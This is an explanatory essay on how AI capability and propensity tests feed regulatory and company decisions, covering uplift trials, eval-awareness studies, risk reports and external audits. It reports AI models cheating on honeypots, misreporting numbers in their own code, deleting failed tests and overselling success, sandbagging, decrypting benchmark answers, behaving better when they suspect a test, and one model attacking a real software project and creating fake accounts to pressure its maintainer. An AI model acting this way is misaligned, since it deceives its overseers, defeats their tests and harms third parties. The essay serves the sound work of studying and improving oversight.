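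This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the percentages reflect only nine people who finished, four in the model group and five in the internet group. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the model group, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

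Both results can be right, because a correct answer is only one part of a laboratory project. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 55% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If a model raises the chance on one step to 70%, the chance of completing the project rises to about 6%, and a trial of this size would almost certainly miss the difference. If the model raises the chance on all five steps to 70%, the chance of completing the project rises to about 17%. A benchmark that covers only one step can show a large gain in either case.

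How much a model helps also depends on the user. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices assisted by similar models, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. A more skilled user, or a product that needs less skill, could close some of that gap without any change in the underlying model. The need for hands-on laboratory skill has the opposite effect, because a model can describe a technique better than it can teach someone to perform it.

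Uplift trials are also slow. The laboratory trial tested mid-2025 models, and companies had released better ones by the time its results came out. A regulator deciding about a new model will usually have up-to-date benchmark scores but an uplift trial of an older one.

Companies partly fill this gap with smaller exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, with 16 people in each. Thirteen in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days; the equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't work, and it is hard to know how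 much danger there is in helping someone produce them faster.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Participants and graders estimated those time savings, and such estimates can be badly wrong. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

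Models of that period already did well on programming benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly used self-contained problems whose solutions a program could check, while the developers had to produce code that met the standards of a large, mature project. They spent part of their time checking and correcting what the AI had written.

The finding applies to experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, and METR's later results suggest that AI now saves time. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. As AI becomes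 more useful, the results of such trials matter more, but the trials become harder to run because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. This is not the same measure as the time a developer takes to finish one task, but the 2025 slowdown is still not a reliable description of current models.

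A November 2026 comparison by the research group Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, shows the gap persists with much stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch also gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

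These are one organisation's tasks, and another employer might have found a different gap. But the index gives a single number for general ability, and two models with the same number can be good at different things. The index correctly placed both models among the strongest available. Epoch could not use it to choose between them for its own research, and it would not help a regulator judge which could do more harm in a particular kind of attack.

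### Behaviour in tests and behaviour at work

Another difficulty with propensity tests is that a model may behave well only while it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than when they faced similar decisions in real use. The models were working as agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, on long tasks in which they came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do.

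An experiment suggested that these gaps arise partly because agents misjudge what a test measures. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed the rate in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often stated a wrong objective for the test. An agent that thinks the test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would obey outside the test.

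The tests made the models seem worse than they were, which looks like the safer kind of error for a regulator, but it would be unwise to rely on tests erring in that direction. If models get better at guessing what a test is for, their scores may rise with no change in how they behave in real use, and the gap could shrink or reverse. The comparison also depends on how well Hsu and Arnesen matched the two sets of decisions. If the obstacles in real use were milder than those in the tests, some of the gap reflects that difference in difficulty rather than the models' beliefs.

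A week later, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong seemed to contradict the finding that mentioning a test makes no difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and added a line at the start saying it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. About 16 independent runs in each condition would be enough to distinguish a 27-point fall from chance, but a 4-point fall would need roughly 1,200.

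The results may not actually contradict each other. The added line told the model it was in a test and hinted that the test was about its behaviour, which came close to stating the objective. The models and behaviours also differed. The experiment took a couple of days and its author called it very tentative, but it shows that a model's cheating rate can depend heavily on one sentence that real users would never write.

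Fable 5.2 had also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider set of tests, against about 30% for the next best model. The work that the automatic graders marked as cheating looked honest at first, but closer inspection showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a programming task that wasn't a honeypot, so a developer who saw only the honeypot results would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

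### How often models recognise a test, and what follows

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures evaluation awareness using both a model's internal activity and what it writes. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

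Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, the 43% is very hard to use. For example, an audit might find misconduct in 2% of transcripts. The rate without awareness could be as high as 45% if awareness made the model behave well in all the affected cases, or zero if awareness caused the misconduct, as a wrong guess about the objective might. The true rate is presumably far below 45%, but the published figure doesn't narrow the range.

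Chinese models are also becoming more aware that they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI with fictional events that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the Chinese models' awareness rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models, among which Claude Opus 4.5 had scored almost 80%. Neo Research attributes the rise to a general improvement in ability, which suggests that other developers should expect the same. Its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, since the tests differ and a model that calls a scenario fictional may still act as it would have otherwise.

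Recognising a test can distort capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web, but worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. This inflated its score as a measure of web research, though it also revealed a skill that the benchmark was not meant to test. A model could also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have observed this in experiments.

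### Replaying an incident

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute went wrong in July 2026 when Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario under different conditions and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

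The model may have attacked because it thought the target was part of an exercise. But telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the explanation, though the institute could not be sure that the model believed the statement. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned.

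Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may have become better at noticing tests. A simple formula shows why the attack rate alone cannot separate the two:

*A* = *qT* + (1 − *q*)*R*

Here *A* is the attack rate the tester observes, *q* is the share of runs in which the model thinks it is being tested, *T* is its attack rate in those runs, and *R* is its attack rate when it thinks the situation is real. The public needs to know *R*. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks 40% of the time otherwise. If *q* rises from 25% to 75%, the observed rate falls from 30% to 10% even though *R* has not changed. A drop in *R* could produce the same fall.

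Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test won't reliably isolate *R*, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic examines internal activity for this reason. The runs in which a model does mention a test may also be the ones with the most artificial details, so the two groups may differ in more than the model's belief. It is more informative to change that belief deliberately and measure the effect, as peralice did with one added line. It is easier to convince a model that it is in a test than that it isn't.

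### Tests drawn from real use

Another approach is to build the test from real conversations, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue from there. Ordinary tests start from a list of worrying behaviours, and OpenAI points out that this biases them towards contexts in which those behaviours have already occurred. A large sample of past conversations can also reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

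The method works best for fairly common failures. A new model may attract users or uses that last month's conversations don't include. People planning serious attacks are also very rare, so a sample of ordinary traffic may not include any. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour.

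There is some evidence that tests based on real failures predict behaviour outside the test. While working on models that run for long periods, OpenAI turned failures it had observed into new evaluations, and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in production. The company was assessing its own work, but most propensity tests lack this kind of check against behaviour in production.

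Outsiders can measure real behaviour directly if they have the records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Selena Zhang of the research organisation Transluce (2026), examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of overselling success, such as deleting a test the agent had failed to convert and then declaring the whole set converted. Each figure amounts to roughly 170 sessions, enough to estimate a rate and to check whether a test given before release would have predicted it. Evaluators cannot validate a test for weapons assistance this way, because waiting for that many real cases would be too dangerous.

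## How results become decisions, and who checks them

Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt, tools or training.

A little probability shows how lopsided this is. Suppose testers think beforehand that the model has the ability with probability *π*, and that they would bring it out with probability *e* if it were there. After a failed attempt, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

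*π*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *πe*)

With *π* at 30%, a failure lowers the probability to only about 15% if *e* is 60%, but to about 4% if *e* is 90%. A success would raise it to nearly 100% in both cases. So how much a failure lowers the probability depends heavily on *e*, which reflects the testers' skill and access as much as the model.

Researchers can roughly estimate *e* by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether testers who don't know the password can recover the ability. Training the model further on a few good demonstrations is often enough. But an ability may be easier to recover when researchers trained the model to hide it than when the model learned to hide it on its own.

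### What the testers are willing to certify

In the November 2023 founding document for its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government said the institute's evaluations were not comprehensive and were not meant to designate any system "safe". The institute favours testing models at intervals throughout their life. It would test again when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds something like web search or fine-tuning, and when outside advances let users get more out of the model. A third party's work can therefore make a clean result out of date.

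In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted company safety frameworks built around capability tests. By early 2025, it was arguing that capability tests just before a public release are not enough by themselves, partly because the company may have already been using the model internally for months, or someone may steal it. METR still runs capability tests, but increasingly treats them as one kind of evidence among several.

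The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends outside assessment mainly for models near or past a capability threshold, for new kinds of safeguard, and for specialised or classified subjects in which a developer lacks data or expertise. It thinks outsiders can complement but not replace a company's internal processes, and that the field of outside assessors is still young. Developers do know their own systems best, but they also decide when a model is near a threshold, which is the judgement outsiders would most want to check.

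### Releasing a model when the tests are inconclusive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping to make biological weapons. For every earlier model, Anthropic had ruled out that the model crossed the threshold requiring these protections. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. In one small trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

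Such a safeguard is worth having when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is, and *C* is the burden the safeguard imposes, mostly extra computing and refusals of harmless questions. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, any probability above 0.1% is enough. Withholding the model altogether imposes a far larger burden, so it takes a higher probability to justify. An inconclusive test can therefore justify adding filters without justifying a ban on release.

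The precaution only helps if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not cover these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months and then retroactively revised its risk rating, though to no worse than "low". Contractors are an unlikely source of biological weapons, but capability testing could not have found this gap. A developer that adds safeguards instead of determining what its model can do also has to check that the safeguards are working.

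### A dispute over one threshold

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which nobody in the dispute thought had happened. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. For the doubling to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" it, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

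Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the combined growth rate. Improving the methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive to double the pace, and perhaps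 10 times after several months, when they have used up the easier ideas.

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two and therefore concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, as ai.rud.is noted. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems.

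METR read a private version of the report, which was worded less definitely than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure this quantity to within a few per cent.

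METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed what it called an early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by July, so the disagreement was narrower than METR's finding alone suggests.

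On the same day, METR published a second, broader document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, forecasts and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR, which is best known for testing models, therefore made perhaps its most consequential judgement of the year without testing the newest ones.

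Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main published figure came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The interval around that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

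The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more impressive than it was. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI's contribution is simply subtracted, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the actual pace was only about 1.7 times that. Zinner says the policy uses two baselines, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it had seen before such help. The two can give different answers from the same data. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the report and the policy together and concluded that the threshold had been crossed.

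Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the declaration was about a trend rather than that particular model. However, Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

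There is a good case for letting a company's expectations count towards a threshold. Benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research that produced it, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Waiting for proof could mean acting one or two model generations too late. But if a threshold depends on what a company expects, the company can avoid meeting it by expecting something else, and outsiders have little evidence to check its judgment either way.

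Readers have even less evidence because of the redactions. METR stated its conclusions about the risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included forecasts for future models and METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the continued speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it also included an analysis of what might slow progress. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was allowed to describe where redactions affected its conclusions, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

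The episode was partly a failure of measurement, but a better benchmark would not have settled it. The threshold depends on a cause (AI, as opposed to more staff or computing power) and on a forecast, and a benchmark measures neither. The decision therefore depended on how informed people weighed ambiguous evidence. Readers can reasonably demand that someone independent also makes such a judgement, and that the reasons are public where possible.

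Following the decision, Anthropic plans under its policy to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search it for dangerous behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans more research on security and more systematic tests of how its models behave. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Crossing this threshold therefore does not stop development, so Anthropic has less to lose by declaring early that it has been crossed.

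### Reports that leave out the reasoning

A company can publish many test scores without explaining how they led it to conclude that the risk is low. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. He said their models often did well on tests of biological or cyber ability, but the companies concluded that the models were not too dangerous without saying what score would have changed their minds.

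The most detailed criticism of this kind came from METR, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that people are known to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had considered full automation without asking whether a large but partial speed-up could be dangerous too.

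METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because it had its own test results and because by May nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The conclusion was right, but the published argument didn't support it. Anyone who judges companies only by whether they turn out to be right would miss this weakness, and the same kind of argument may lead to a wrong conclusion next time.

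Some proposals would standardise what developers disclose. STREAM, from 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological capability. Developers would report how the test relates to the threat, how they elicited and graded the model's answers, how people did on the same tasks, and how the results led to the conclusion. Another proposal, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, concerns the conditions under which outside assessors work. Both make it easier to see when a conclusion doesn't follow from the results, though they don't improve the tests themselves.

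Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these risk reports but came round to them because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet. He still expects companies to modify thresholds when crossing one seems harmless. A regulator who treats every admission as a violation will probably get less candid reports.

### How much outsiders can see

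Assessors who can only send a model prompts and read its answers have "black-box" access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduces a paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more. With "white-box" access, auditors can examine a model's internal activity, use it to search for attacks more efficiently, and train the model further to see what it can be made to do. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. All of this raises *e* in the earlier formula, so a failure to find a dangerous ability becomes better evidence that it isn't there.

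Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes deeper access more urgent. Outside testers also have little time, with access ranging from none before release to more than 20 working days. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, concludes that METR, Apollo and the American government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

Both developers and assessors worry about leaks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an assessor who runs secret test questions on a developer's computers may reveal them to the developer. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders inspect a company's sensitive material and publish only their conclusion. These outsiders could also build expertise in detecting deceptive models and use it across several developers, provided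 outside assessment becomes normal and not a favour from one company. That would be better than relying on the company's word alone, but METR's experience with Anthropic shows that the public has to trust the assessor instead.

The terms of external review can vary a lot even between the same two organisations. For its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its assessment of research acceleration, which it published two weeks later with heavy redactions.

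### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with an employee's access. Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators in 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

- Apollo Research will place a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
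- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

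Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him on the facts, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment, the White House accord. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step, but the details are not final.

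Some of the conditions are reassuring. Transluce takes no payment and will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. Apollo's terms rule out redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

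Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This looks like the most serious restriction. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a one-off jump. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An assessor that can publish findings only about released models might describe them accurately and still mislead readers about where the company is now.

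### Who may audit, and who audits the government?

Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their voluntary commitments cover internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

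The accord also does not define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves open who is qualified, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from accreditation rules that favour established auditors, but the gap is real. Financial auditors work from agreed accounting standards. AI auditors can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but they have no accepted way to tell whether those were the right tests.

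A government institute that checks AI evaluations has no product to sell, but it may still face political pressure. The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Governments are entitled to know what their own testers find, and quick reporting could help in an emergency. But the White House also promotes the industry and negotiates with the companies, so it has reasons to want particular results. If officials pass findings along informally, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone softened or delayed them.
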